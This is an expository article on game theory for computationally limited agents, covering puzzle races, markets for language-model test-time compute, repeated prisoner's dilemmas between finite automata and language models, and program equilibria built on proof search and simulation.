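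A proof that P equals NP would do much more damage, because it would mean that no one-way functions exist. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the October result does not show this. Quanta Magazine reports that Pass and Yanyi Liu tied the existence of one-way functions to a single problem about Kolmogorov complexity, which concerns how hard it is to tell random strings from patterned ones.

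The theorem needs only one secure function, so attacks on particular encryption schemes matter less to it. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* describes two such attacks. In 2022, researchers broke SIKE, a candidate for quantum-resistant encryption, with an hour of computation on an ordinary PC. In August 2026, an AI-assisted attack reduced the estimated computation needed to break McEliece, a scheme nearly 50 years old, to below the official security threshold. Anyone running the race would still have to pick a function and hope it is secure.

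### The payoff rule and the effect of a cap

Halpern and colleagues also claim that their game has no ε-equilibrium for any ε, however large, because a player can solve $B$ extra puzzles and gain about $B$. This is false for their game, because the winner gets 1 whatever the margin of victory. It would be true if the payoff were the difference in puzzles solved. Two programs that solve nothing tie at 0, and neither player can gain more than 1 by switching, so they are in a 1-equilibrium. The theorem still holds because it requires only that, for each ε, some game has no ε-equilibrium, and a game with a prize larger than ε has none.

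Suppose each player's payoff is the difference between its count and its rival's. A player can't change its rival's count, so it should maximise its own expected count. The original race still has no equilibrium with this payoff, because a longer running time always allows a higher count.

A hard cap guarantees that a best program exists. Suppose that $n$ is 1,024, each guess takes one step, and both players have a cap of 2 million steps. Exhaustive search solves the first two puzzles in at most 1,049,600 steps. The remaining 950,400 guesses have about a 1 in 1,100 chance of solving the third. A developer might do better by storing some answers in advance. But under any cap, a program can behave in only finitely many ways in a given game, so one of them has the highest expected count. If both players use it, they are in equilibrium under the difference rule. Neither needs to randomise, because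 mixing programs never raises the expected count above the best fixed program's.

Under the original rule, in which only winning matters, a cap may not be enough. Suppose there are three equally likely kinds of puzzle set, and the cap lets each player run one of three programs. The table gives the number of puzzles each program solves.

| | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
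| Program 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Program 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

All three programs average two puzzles, so every pair of programs is an equilibrium under the difference rule. But program 2 beats program 1 on two of the three sets, program 3 beats program 2 on two, and program 1 beats program 3 on two. If only winning matters, the game is rock-paper-scissors, and an equilibrium requires mixing among the programs, which may again exceed the cap unless the developers do the mixing.

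The players must also be unable to raise their caps. In the 2-million-step example, a developer that bought about a billion more steps would solve the third puzzle and almost always win, giving its rival a reason to do the same.

### A puzzle that nobody can solve

Halpern and colleagues also describe a race to solve a single puzzle with an $n$-bit secret. If only one player solves it, that player gains 1 and the other loses 1. Otherwise, both get 0. If players can run any program, the only equilibrium is for both to solve the puzzle, but if they are limited to polynomial-time programs, it is an equilibrium for both to print a random string.

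This second equilibrium depends on ignoring negligible gains, meaning those that shrink faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in $n$. If these gains counted, a player would have no best response, because it could always slightly raise its chance of winning by making a few more guesses. *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* uses the term "computational Nash equilibrium" for strategies from which no polynomial-time player can gain more than a negligible amount.

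Random guessing is stable only because the puzzle is too hard for the players. In the longer race, a player could always solve one more puzzle by running longer, but here even a longer polynomial running time almost never solves the puzzle. With a fixed budget, whether random guessing is close to an equilibrium depends on the size of the secret. A player capped at a million guesses can solve a 20-bit puzzle most of the time, so random guessing is far from equilibrium. With a 40-bit secret, that player's chance of success is about one in a million, so two players that make one random guess each are in an ε-equilibrium with ε of about one millionth.

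### Providers that choose how much to compute

Companies that sell access to language models can often improve an answer by using more computation, which they charge the user for. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) models this choice as a game between $N$ providers. Each provider $i$ picks a computation level $\theta_i$ from a finite list. The level could be, for example, the number of answers its model writes before choosing one. It determines three average amounts per query, all in dollars: the quality of the answer $q_i$, the price $p_i$ and the provider's generation cost $c_i$. The user gets a value of $V_i = q_i - p_i$.

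A provider's payoff is its market share $s_i$ times its profit per query:

$$U_i = s_i\,(p_i - c_i).$$

If users are perfectly rational, the provider with the highest value gets every query. Otherwise, the shares follow

$$s_i = \frac{e^{\beta V_i}}{e^{\beta V_0} + \sum_j e^{\beta V_j}},$$

where $V_0$ is the value of using no provider and $\beta$ measures how reliably users pick the best offer. At β = 1,000, a provider that offers a tenth of a cent more value than another gets about 2.7 times as many queries. Artola Velasco and colleagues also assume that profit per query rises with the computation level, since providers charge more per token than it costs them.

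The example has two providers, each with a low and a high level. A user values each percentage point of accuracy at $0.02, and both providers charge 25% more than their costs.

| | Accuracy | Quality | Cost | Price | Value to user | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider 1, low | 70% | $1.40 | $0.25 | $0.3125 | $1.0875 | $0.0625 |
| Provider 1, high | 90% | $1.80 | $1.00 | $1.25 | $0.55 | $0.25 |
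| Provider 2, low | 50% | $1.00 | $0.50 | $0.625 | $0.375 | $0.125 |
| Provider 2, high | 95% | $1.90 | $10.00 | $12.50 | −$10.60 | $2.50 |

A rational user picks provider 1 at either level, so provider 1 chooses the high level and earns $0.25 instead of $0.0625. Provider 2 gets no queries whatever it does. The resulting equilibrium is wasteful because the user's value and the provider's profit total $0.80, compared with $1.15 at the low level. The price of anarchy, the ratio of the best possible total to the equilibrium total, is 1.15/0.80, or about 1.44.

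If provider 2 could cut its low-level cost to $0.30 and its price to $0.375, it would offer a value of $0.625. This would beat provider 1's high level, and provider 1 would have to return to the low level. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that, in general, when users are perfectly rational, the provider that can offer the most value serves everyone, at the highest level that still beats the best offer any rival could make.

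### Why the providers reach an equilibrium

The proof uses a potential function, a number that goes up whenever any one provider changes its level and earns more. Since there are finitely many combinations of levels, the number can't rise forever, so the changes must stop at a combination where no provider can gain by changing its level alone. That combination is an equilibrium without mixing. The invoice game has no such function, because a series of profitable changes leads back to the start.

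For perfectly rational users, the potential is

$$\Phi = \log(\text{profit per query of the provider serving users}) + C \times (\text{second-highest value}),$$

where $C$ is a large constant. If the leading provider raises its profit and keeps the users, the first term rises and the second stays the same. If another provider takes the users, the old leader's offer becomes the second-highest, which increases the second term. A large enough $C$ outweighs any fall in the first.

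The example with the cheaper rival shows both kinds of move. Provider 1 starts at its low level and provider 2 at its high level, with natural logarithms and $C = 10$.

| Move | Provider serving the user | Profit | Second-highest value | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Provider 1 | $0.0625 | −$10.60 | −108.8 |
| Provider 1 goes high | Provider 1 | $0.25 | −$10.60 | −107.4 |
| Provider 2 goes low | Provider 2 | $0.075 | $0.55 | 2.9 |
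| Provider 1 goes low | Provider 1 | $0.0625 | $0.625 | 3.5 |

After the third move, neither provider can gain by switching. When users are less than perfectly rational, a different potential works:

$$\Phi = \sum_i \log(p_i - c_i) + \beta \sum_i V_i - \log\Big(e^{\beta V_0} + \sum_i e^{\beta V_i}\Big).$$

If only one provider changes its level, Φ and the logarithm of that provider's payoff change by the same amount, because the terms for the other providers stay the same.

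The argument assumes that providers move one at a time, that costs and prices per level stay fixed, and that each provider can tell which change would raise its profit. It gives no useful bound on the number of moves before the market settles. Nine providers with seven levels each have about 40 million possible combinations, but a simulated market of that size settled after 44 moves.

### Why the puzzle race does not settle

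In the puzzle race, a player that runs for longer always beats one that runs for less time, and there is no penalty for running longer and no upper limit. In the market, users pay for the extra computation. Perfect accuracy is worth only $2.00 to the user in the example, so a provider that charges more than that leaves the user worse off than buying nothing. Giving providers higher levels of computation to choose from wouldn't make them keep outbidding each other, because users would reject the most expensive levels.

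A computation penalty would also limit the puzzle race, but it might not produce an equilibrium in fixed strategies. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and each puzzle solved lowers a player's payoff by 0.6. If the rival solves zero, one or two puzzles, a player's best response is to solve one more than the rival. If the rival solves three, winning would require solving four, for a payoff of −1.4, so the player does better to solve none and accept −1. The rival's best response is then to solve only one, which starts the cycle again.

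The loser of this race pays for its computation and gets nothing for it, so at some point it prefers to give up. Halpern and colleagues mention Bitcoin mining as a case of this kind of escalation, and miners likewise pay for electricity whether or not they find a solution. In the market model, by contrast, a provider that loses its users no longer has to generate answers for them, so it saves nothing by lowering its offer. The offer it leaves in place can keep the leader from raising its computation level.

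### How much computation the market wastes

Artola Velasco and colleagues estimated the waste by simulating nine providers, using measurements from real models. Each provider ran a small Llama or Qwen model from 2024, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. For each question in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the model wrote 1 to 64 answers, and a separate scoring model picked one. The researchers used listed token prices, assumed a 25% margin and valued each percentage point of accuracy at $0.008. They set β to 1,000, based on earlier experiments on human choices.

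The market settled at 16 answers per question, with a price of anarchy of 1.19, meaning that the best choice of levels would have produced 19% more total value. Reducing the assumed margin to 5% did not change the number of answers, because a smaller margin cuts the profit at every level by the same factor, so the same level remains the most profitable.

The result depends heavily on how well users compare providers. With β at 200, the market settled at 32 answers and total value fell from $0.0058 to $0.0047 per question. With β at 100,000, it settled at 4 answers and produced $0.0072, close to the $0.0073 achieved by the proposed auction. Much of the waste therefore arises because users don't reliably pick the best offer, so providers can add computation without losing many users.

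The inefficiency was only about 0.6% in a market with three reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. One of them offered the best value at every level. The 0.6% figure is rougher because the researchers couldn't set the models' reasoning effort directly. Instead, they sorted each model's answers by length into five groups and treated the groups as effort levels. They also discarded answers with almost no reasoning or more than 2,048 tokens, which left 58.5% of the answers to the maths problems.

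### An auction for each task

To remove the incentive to add computation, Artola Velasco and colleagues propose a reverse second-price auction. A user gives a platform some sample queries, and each provider bids a quality and a price. The platform chooses the provider that offers the highest value, defined as quality minus price. The user pays the winner's quality minus the second-best bidder's value.

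The winner's price bid doesn't affect its payment, so each provider does best by bidding its actual cost and choosing the level where quality minus cost is highest. In the original two-provider example, provider 1 would bid its low level at $0.25, offering a value of $1.15, while provider 2 would offer $0.50. The user would pay provider 1 the low level's quality minus provider 2's offer, or $1.40 − $0.50 = $0.90, giving provider 1 a profit of $0.65. At the high level, its profit would be only $0.30.

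The auction always maximises the total, but it doesn't always help the user. In this example the user gets a value of $0.50, slightly less than the $0.55 from the wasteful market equilibrium, and provider 1 takes the whole improvement. In the simulated market with nine providers, user value rose by 29% and the providers' profit fell by 28%. With the three reasoning models, user value rose by 2.8% and profit tripled.

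Providers have to estimate the quality of their answers before bidding, which takes computation. The platform has to check those estimates, so the auction suits coding or maths better than tasks without an agreed measure of quality. Artola Velasco and colleagues show that providers have no reason to exaggerate if the platform bases the payment on an unbiased check of the winner's actual answers. They assume that all users value quality equally, and they warn that providers could collude. If the second-best bidder agreed to make a worse offer, the user would pay more for the same answer.

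## The repeated prisoner's dilemma between machines with little memory

Collusion usually takes more than one auction, because a provider that holds back today expects its rival to return the favour later. The standard model of this kind of cooperation is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Halpern and Pass use these payoffs:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
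|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | −5, 5 |
| A defects | 5, −5 | −3, −3 |

Defecting earns 2 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium of a single round, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

Repeating the game doesn't help if both players know when it ends. Suppose it has ten rounds. Both players defect in round 10 because there is no later round in which to punish them. Nothing they do in round 9 can then change round 10, so they defect in round 9 too, and the same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier round. Each player ends up with −30, when cooperating throughout would have earned 30.

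Backward induction assumes that players can tell when the last round has arrived. A player with very little memory may be unable to.

### Machines that cannot count to the last round

A finite automaton starts in one of its states. Its current state determines its action, and its next state depends on the current one and on the other player's move. Each player sees the other's moves but not its program. The tit-for-tat strategy cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It needs two states, one for each action.

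Two tit-for-tat players cooperate in every round. In a ten-round game, the best response to tit for tat is to cooperate nine times and defect in round 10, for a gain of 2. But an automaton needs ten states to do this, because its opponent makes the same move every time and only its own state can distinguish round 10 from the earlier rounds. To defect at all, an automaton with nine states has to start by round 9, and it then loses at least 6 when tit for tat retaliates. The University of Illinois course slides *Rationality and Complexity* point out that tit for tat is therefore an equilibrium if both players must use between two and nine states. The memory limit makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because constant defection is also still an equilibrium. The best response to constant defection is to defect, which takes only one state.

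Cooperation can survive even when the automata have far more states than the game has rounds. Abraham Neyman proved this in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985). His later survey, *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, gives the exact bounds. For any whole number $k$ and any large enough number of rounds $T$, if both automata have between $T^{1/k}$ and $T^k$ states, then some equilibrium in mixed strategies gives the players an average payoff within $1/k$ of full cooperation. For $k = 3$ and 1,000 rounds, the range is ten to a billion states, provided that 1,000 rounds is enough for the theorem to apply.

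An automaton with a billion states could easily count to 1,000, so the equilibrium has to keep its memory busy with something else. The University of Illinois slides describe how Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis did this in 1994:

1. Each player opens with a random sequence of $d$ moves, its "business card".
2. The players spend another $d$ rounds evening out any difference in score.
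3. They cooperate for a number of rounds, play back the two cards combined into one sequence, and repeat this loop until the game ends.

If a player departs from the plan, the other defects for the rest of the game. With $d = 20$ there are about a million possible cards, and an automaton must be in a different state after each one to play it back correctly. The players can choose $d$ so that remembering the card takes up nearly all their states.

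Roughly speaking, suppose that an automaton uses $L$ states per card by repeating the same loop. Counting to the last round for just one card would take about $T$ states, so the automaton would have to drop roughly $T/L$ other cards to make room. Whenever one of those cards came up, it would fail the test and face permanent punishment, which loses far more than one late defection gains. Rubinstein (2021, revised August 2026) calls the opening sequence in Neyman's equilibrium "a password to heaven" in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*.

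Neyman's later paper *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* extends the result to other two-player games and shows that only one of the two automata has to stay below exponential size. If both have at least $e^{cT}$ states, where $c$ is a constant that depends on the game, the equilibria are the ordinary ones and the players defect throughout.

An automaton with exponentially many states needs little memory to record which state it is in. In a ten-round game, the other player's earlier moves at the start of a round can form 1,023 different sequences in total, counting the empty sequence before the first round. An automaton with one state for each sequence can play any strategy, and ten bits are enough to record its current state. In general, one bit per round is enough, so an agent that keeps a transcript of the other player's moves has enough memory for the ordinary equilibrium.

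These equilibria are also fragile. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* objects that they work by exhausting the machine with a complicated pattern, and that any noise makes the pattern collapse. A single garbled move during the playback of a card would trigger permanent punishment. Halpern and Pass add that such elaborate strategies poorly explain why people cooperate.

### Putting a price on memory

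Players may also have unlimited memory but prefer to use less of it. *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986) studies an infinitely repeated game in which players care first about their average payoff and, when payoffs tie, prefer the machine with fewer states. Even this slight preference for simplicity prevents two tit-for-tat machines from being in equilibrium. They never defect against each other, so either player can delete its machine's defecting state without lowering its payoff. That machine then always cooperates, and the other player does better by always defecting.

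Rubinstein concluded that permanent cooperation cannot be a solution of this game. This conclusion assumes that players can simplify their machines during the game as well as before it. If they choose a machine only once, before play, they can cooperate using one described in Rubinstein's later account. It defects in the first round, starts cooperating once it has seen the other player defect, and returns to defecting if the other player defects again. Both players need the defecting state for the first round, so neither can delete it in advance. But the state goes unused after that round, and a player that could still simplify would remove it.

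Hernández and Solan (2014), in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, show that the full range of payoffs in the folk theorem returns if using more memory lowers a player's payoff and players can choose their automata at random. Under the folk theorem, any achievable payoffs in an infinitely repeated game can be an equilibrium if each player gets more than it could guarantee itself.

Halpern and Pass avoid Rubinstein's problem by having the game report the other player's last move before each round. Tit for tat then needs no memory, so its threat to retaliate adds nothing to its complexity. A program that does use memory loses at least $\alpha$. Payoffs in round $m$ are multiplied by $\delta^m$, where $\delta$ is between 0.5 and 1, so later rounds count for less. Halpern and Pass prove that if the game has $N > 2$ rounds, tit for tat is an equilibrium when

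$$\alpha \ge 2\delta^N.$$

A player facing tit for tat has three ways to deviate:

- It can count the rounds and defect only in the last one. This gains $2\delta^N$ but requires memory, so it isn't worthwhile if $\alpha$ is at least that large.
- It can defect in an earlier round $k$. This gains $2\delta^k$ and then loses at least $6\delta^{k+1}$. With δ = 0.9, the loss is 2.7 times the gain.
- It can do without memory and defect at random. But it can't aim for the last round, and its first defection is at least as likely to come earlier. If $p$ is the probability that it comes in the last round, the expected gain is at most $p\,\delta^{N-1}(2 - 4\delta)$, which is negative for δ above 0.5.

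With δ = 0.9, the threshold for α is about 0.70 for 10 rounds, 0.24 for 20 and 0.01 for 50. It falls because discounting makes a gain in the last round worth less the later that round comes. Without discounting, the threshold would be 2 for a game of any length, and for that case Halpern and Pass assume that the penalty for using memory grows without limit as the number of rounds increases.

They also consider a game in which using memory lowers only one player's payoff. That player uses tit for tat, while the other cooperates until the last round and then defects. For these strategies to be an equilibrium, the reduction α must be larger than before. The tit-for-tat player could now gain by defecting in both of the last two rounds, since its opponent will defect in round $N$ anyway. α must be at least as large as this gain, which is $2\delta^{N-1} + 2\delta^N$, or about 1.47 for 10 rounds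 and 0.02 for 50.

### Finding a best response to an automaton

A best response to tit for tat is easy to find, but best responses to other automata can be much harder to find. *The Complexity of Computing Best-Response Automata in Repeated Games* (Gilboa, 1988) shows that a player who knows its opponents' automata can find a best response in polynomial time if the number of players is fixed. The problem becomes difficult if the number of players can grow, because each new opponent multiplies the number of possible combinations of states. Ten opponents with 100 states each can be in $10^{20}$ combinations.

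Elchanan Ben-Porath showed that when a player knows only the probability of facing each automaton, finding its best strategy is no longer a polynomial-time problem unless the number of possible automata is known in advance. Papadimitriou found that designing the best automaton also gets harder as the limit on its size tightens. A tight memory limit can therefore support a cooperative equilibrium but also make a player's best strategy harder to find.

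Limits on running time raise a similar problem. Chen and Tang model players as time-limited programs and show that computing a best response to a strategy is much harder than running the strategy. So two agents with the same budget may each be able to play a strategy without either being able to find the best response to it.

### The dispute over the folk theorem

The folk theorem allows many equilibria in repeated games, but how hard it is to find one depends on the number of players. Michael Littman and Peter Stone gave an efficient method for two players in 2005. Christian Borgs and colleagues proved in 2010 that with three or more players, finding even a close approximation to an equilibrium is as hard as any problem in PPAD. Their proof turns any one-shot game into a repeated game with one more player, so that solving the repeated game also solves the original.

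The difficulty comes from punishment. Suppose two players punish a third. Each punisher chooses 0 or 1, and the third player guesses a bit. The third player gets 0 if both punishers choose the bit it didn't guess, and 1 otherwise. If the punishers toss separate fair coins, the third player gets 3/4 on average, and the punishers can't lower this as long as they randomize independently. If they both follow one secret coin toss, the third player gets only 1/2 on average. Linear programming can efficiently find the best punishment that uses shared randomness, but the punishers have no private channel through which to share it.

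Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, solve this with public-key encryption, which lets two parties exchange a secret while others watch. The players follow a fixed sequence of actions. If one deviates, the others use their moves to send each other an encrypted random seed. They feed the seed into a pseudorandom function and use its output to coordinate a punishment that the deviator can't usefully predict.

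Halpern and colleagues accept the proof by Borgs and colleagues but reject the conclusion that these equilibria can't feasibly be computed. Borgs and colleagues let a deviating player use unlimited computation, which would break any encryption the players used, and gave players no memory of earlier computations, so they couldn't have stored a key. If all players run in polynomial time and can remember what they have computed, an ε-equilibrium can be found in polynomial time.

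Punishing a deviator forever may also hurt the punishers, who might then prefer to stop. Halpern and colleagues therefore give a second version with shorter punishments, in which carrying out the threat is approximately optimal. The players also replace their keys regularly, so a player who happened to have the right key could not benefit from it for long.

Like the puzzle-race theorem, this one doesn't cover agents with a fixed number of steps or tokens. The encryption also takes many moves. If each move carries one bit, a 2,048-bit message takes 2,048 rounds, far more than most games between language models have.

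### Round counters and transcripts

Halpern and Pass suggest testing their explanation by giving players a counter that shows how many rounds remain. If players cooperated less with the counter, this would suggest that they cooperate without it because keeping count takes effort.

In the machine game, the counter removes cooperation completely. A program can read "one round left" and defect without using any memory, so it gains $2\delta^N$ and backward induction applies again. A prompt that gives a language model the round number and the length of the game has the same effect. So does a notes file in which an agent records each round, if reading it doesn't lower the agent's payoff.

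Some developers restrict what the model can see. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) describes a 30-round game in which a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model saw only the ten most recent rounds. With two actions per player, such a window can hold about a million histories, so an automaton with about that many states can carry out any fixed rule for responding to it. But if both players have always cooperated, the window looks the same in every round from 11 to 30. Without a round number, a player couldn't recognise round 30 even if it knew the length of the game, and tit for tat would be an equilibrium with the payoffs above. The experiment's prompt did not reveal the length and said that the game would probably continue.

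### Language models in repeated dilemmas

Language models can usually predict when a short game will end, but many of them still cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) covers 25 models and 7,668 ten-round sequences. Some models cooperated more than 54% of the time in round 9 and never in round 10. Others cooperated most of the time even in the last round, when nobody could punish them for defecting.

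The first group's behaviour resembles the best response to tit for tat by a player that can count rounds. But two such players aren't in equilibrium, because each could gain by defecting one round earlier. These models seem to take the first step of backward induction and then stop. The models that kept cooperating often mentioned fairness and mutual benefit in their reasoning, even in round 10. They may value cooperation for its own sake, or they may not apply backward induction here. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

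Cooperating to the end may be close to equilibrium anyway. With Halpern and Pass's payoffs and no discounting, if both players use tit-for-tat, either can gain at most 2 by deviating alone, however long the game lasts. That is 0.2 per round over ten rounds and 0.02 over 100. In his 1986 paper, Rubinstein credits Roy Radner with using approximate equilibrium this way to explain cooperation in games of known length.

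In other games, cooperation fades more gradually. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had Gemini Pro agents bid for a shared resource and choose production levels. The agents reasoned explicitly about how many rounds were left. In the model Yao and colleagues fitted to their behaviour, the weight on other players' payoffs shrinks in proportion to the remaining share of the game. Full backward induction would set this weight to zero from the start. However, some prompts explained how cooperation would help and told the agents to try it, so these agents didn't discover cooperation unaided.

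When the length of the game is hidden, cooperation does not show that a model has failed to reason backwards. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports cooperation rates of 89% to 95% through all 15 rounds of a game in which players could also send messages. The prompt gave the current round number but not the total, so the models could not reason back from a known last round. The first version of the paper compared their play with constant defection, and the second corrected this. In an earlier experiment, *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025), Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large generally became more cooperative as the rounds went on.

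A random ending gives a clearer test, because players can calculate whether cooperation is worthwhile. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) compares games of known length with games in which a dice roll decides whether play continues, matched so that they last equally long on average. In each round, both players get 65 if they cooperate and 35 if they defect, while a player that defects against a cooperator gets 100. Suppose the game continues with probability 3/4 after each round, so that it lasts four rounds on average, and the other player cooperates until its opponent defects, then always defects. Cooperating throughout then gives an expected total of 65 × 4 = 260, while defecting from the start gives 100 + 35 × 3 = 205. Cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium, although it can't be in a game known to last exactly four rounds.

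A model can choose the wrong strategy because it miscalculates how long a match will last. In a tournament described in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), each match had a 75% chance of ending after every round. A Gemini model took this to mean an average of four rounds, when the correct figure is about 1.33, and decided to cooperate. The payoffs were 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 5 for defecting against a cooperator. Against an opponent that never cooperates again after a defection, a four-round average would make cooperation worth 12 and defection 8. With the correct average, cooperation is worth 4 and defection about 5.33, so defection is the better response.

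## Programs that read each other before they cooperate

A one-shot prisoner's dilemma has no later round in which to punish a defector, but a program can still respond to defection if it can read the other player's code before it acts. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies a game in which each player submits a program that receives the text of both programs before choosing an action. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game.

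Tennenholtz's program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. With the payoffs from the previous section, two copies earn 3 each. A player that submits anything else faces a defector and earns at most −3, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium. Tennenholtz also extends the folk theorem from repeated games to one-shot games played this way, although the players must choose their actions independently.

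The identity test needs little computation. Comparing two files takes roughly as many steps as the shorter one has characters, so an agent with a hard cap slightly above that can carry out the strategy exactly.

However, the test is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) points out that two such programs defect against each other if one contains an extra comment, or if one is written in Python and the other in C++. Either developer could then gain 6 by submitting an exact copy of the other's program. But if both developers do this at once, they only swap programs, and the programs still defect.

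### Searching for a proof of cooperation

Critch replaces the identity test with a search for a proof. The program checks whether any text of at most $k$ characters is a valid proof that the opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proofs use a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) calls this program DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". If the formal system proves only true statements, DUPOC never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

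Two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other if $k$ is large enough, even though each must first find a proof that the other will cooperate. When Critch and colleagues asked roughly 100 computer science students and academics what would happen, around 95% guessed that both searches would run out without finding a proof and both programs would defect.

The explanation is Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. It states that a formal system that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P. Here, P is the statement "both copies of DUPOC cooperate". The conditional follows from the code, because if a short enough proof of P exists, both searches find it and both programs cooperate. The theorem then implies that P has a proof.

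That proof might still be longer than $k$ characters. Critch therefore proves a version for proofs of limited length. Write $\Box_n P$ for "P has a proof of at most $n$ characters", $p(k)$ for a statement about the number $k$, and $\vdash$ for "the system can prove". Then there is a threshold $\hat{k}$ such that

$$\vdash \forall k\,\big(\Box_{f(k)}\,p(k) \to p(k)\big) \quad \text{implies} \quad \vdash \forall k > \hat{k},\; p(k).$$

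The theorem has two conditions:

- The formal system can represent every computable function, write the number $k$ in about $\log k$ characters, and use abbreviations.
- The function $f$ is computable and grows faster than $E(c \log k)$ for every constant $c$. Here $E(n)$ is the number of characters the system needs to prove that a given $n$-character proof exists.

For DUPOC, $f(k)$ is $k$. Critch expects $E(n)$ to be roughly proportional to $n$ in a well-designed system. If it is, $f$ only has to grow faster than $\log k$.

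The proof uses a sentence Ψ that refers to itself:

1. Construct Ψ so that it means "if Ψ has a short proof, the programs cooperate". Logicians have a standard method for this.
2. Suppose that Ψ has a short proof. Combining it with a check that the proof exists gives a slightly longer proof that the programs cooperate.
3. The programs find this longer proof and cooperate. So if Ψ has a short proof, the programs cooperate, which is what Ψ states. This proves Ψ.
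4. For large $k$, the proof of Ψ is itself short, so the programs cooperate.

The limit matters in steps 2 and 4. Most of the argument has a fixed length, and applying it to a particular $k$ adds length that grows much more slowly than $k$, so the whole argument fits within the limit once $k$ is large enough.

### Budgets below the threshold

The theorem doesn't cover any $k$ below the threshold, and no one has calculated the threshold. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, give a computer-checked proof that two copies of DUPOC cooperate for every sufficiently large $k$. They replace Critch's estimate of $E$ with a proven upper bound, a polynomial of degree 16. Ignoring constants, $k$ stays above $(\log_2 k)^{16}$ only once it passes about $3 \times 10^{32}$. Such a bound doesn't guarantee cooperation at practical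 proof lengths, although the actual threshold could be far lower.

If $k$ is too small to prove anything about any opponent, DUPOC always defects, and two copies are in the ordinary equilibrium of mutual defection. For some larger values of $k$, DUPOC may be able to prove that an unconditional cooperator cooperates but be unable to complete the self-referential proof. Two copies then still defect, but either could gain 6 by switching to unconditional cooperation. Increasing $k$ may therefore end the equilibrium of mutual defection before it makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium.

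The limit $k$ also applies to the proof's length, but finding the proof can take far longer than checking it. An alphabet of 64 characters allows about $10^{18}$ texts of only ten characters. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search, so a program that tries the right proof first would finish in a fraction of a second. Developers could publish such a proof with their code, and each agent's budget would then only need to cover checking it.

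### Unequal budgets and unreadable opponents

Critch also covers different programs with different limits, $m$ and $n$. They cooperate if both limits are above a threshold and each program searches for longer proofs when its opponent's code is longer. In an efficient proof system, the extra proof length has to grow slightly faster than the length of the code. An agent with a hard cap eventually can't extend its search any further, so it may cooperate with an opponent whose code is short and defect against an equally cooperative one whose code is long.

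A program's default action when its proof search fails also affects whether opponents benefit from being hard to read. Critch and colleagues compare DUPOC with its mirror image, CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect. When the proof-length limit $k$ is ten characters, CUPOD cooperates even with a program that always defects, because no proof is that short. When $k$ is a billion, it finds the proof and defects. Two copies of CUPOD cooperate if $k$ is too small to prove anything but defect once $k$ is large enough, by the same self-referential argument that shows two copies of DUPOC cooperate.

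A developer could therefore exploit CUPOD by writing a defecting program so convoluted that no proof of its defection fits within $k$ characters. That program would earn 5 against CUPOD but −3 against DUPOC. DUPOC's drawback is that it also defects against cooperative programs that it can't analyse.

Critch and colleagues left open what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. Duclaux and colleagues prove that, in their formal system, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates for every $k$. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other and every proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must choose opposite actions. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

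Other pairings remain unresolved because a program may have to prove that its opponent's search fails. Checking every text of up to $k$ characters shows that a search has failed, but a proof that it fails may need more than $k$ characters. Of the 78 pairings that Duclaux and colleagues studied, nine depend on this unsolved problem.

### Simulating the opponent

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that needs no proofs. It cooperates with a small probability ε (unrelated to the ε in ε-equilibrium). Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's simulated move. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, with the simulation in place of the previous round. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that simulating and proof-searching programs can also cooperate with each other.

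When two copies meet, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first, and so on until one of them cooperates outright. The programs above it then copy this action. With ε = 0.05, the chain averages 1/0.05 = 20 levels, including the original program.

A player facing this program can't gain by defecting. If its own program cooperates with probability $q$, the simulating program cooperates with probability $\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)q$. With the payoffs above, cooperating costs a player 2, and the other side's cooperation is worth 8 to it, so it expects

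$$-3 - 2q + 8\big(\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)q\big).$$

This rises with $q$ as long as ε is below 3/4. With ε = 0.05, always cooperating earns 3 and always defecting earns −2.6.

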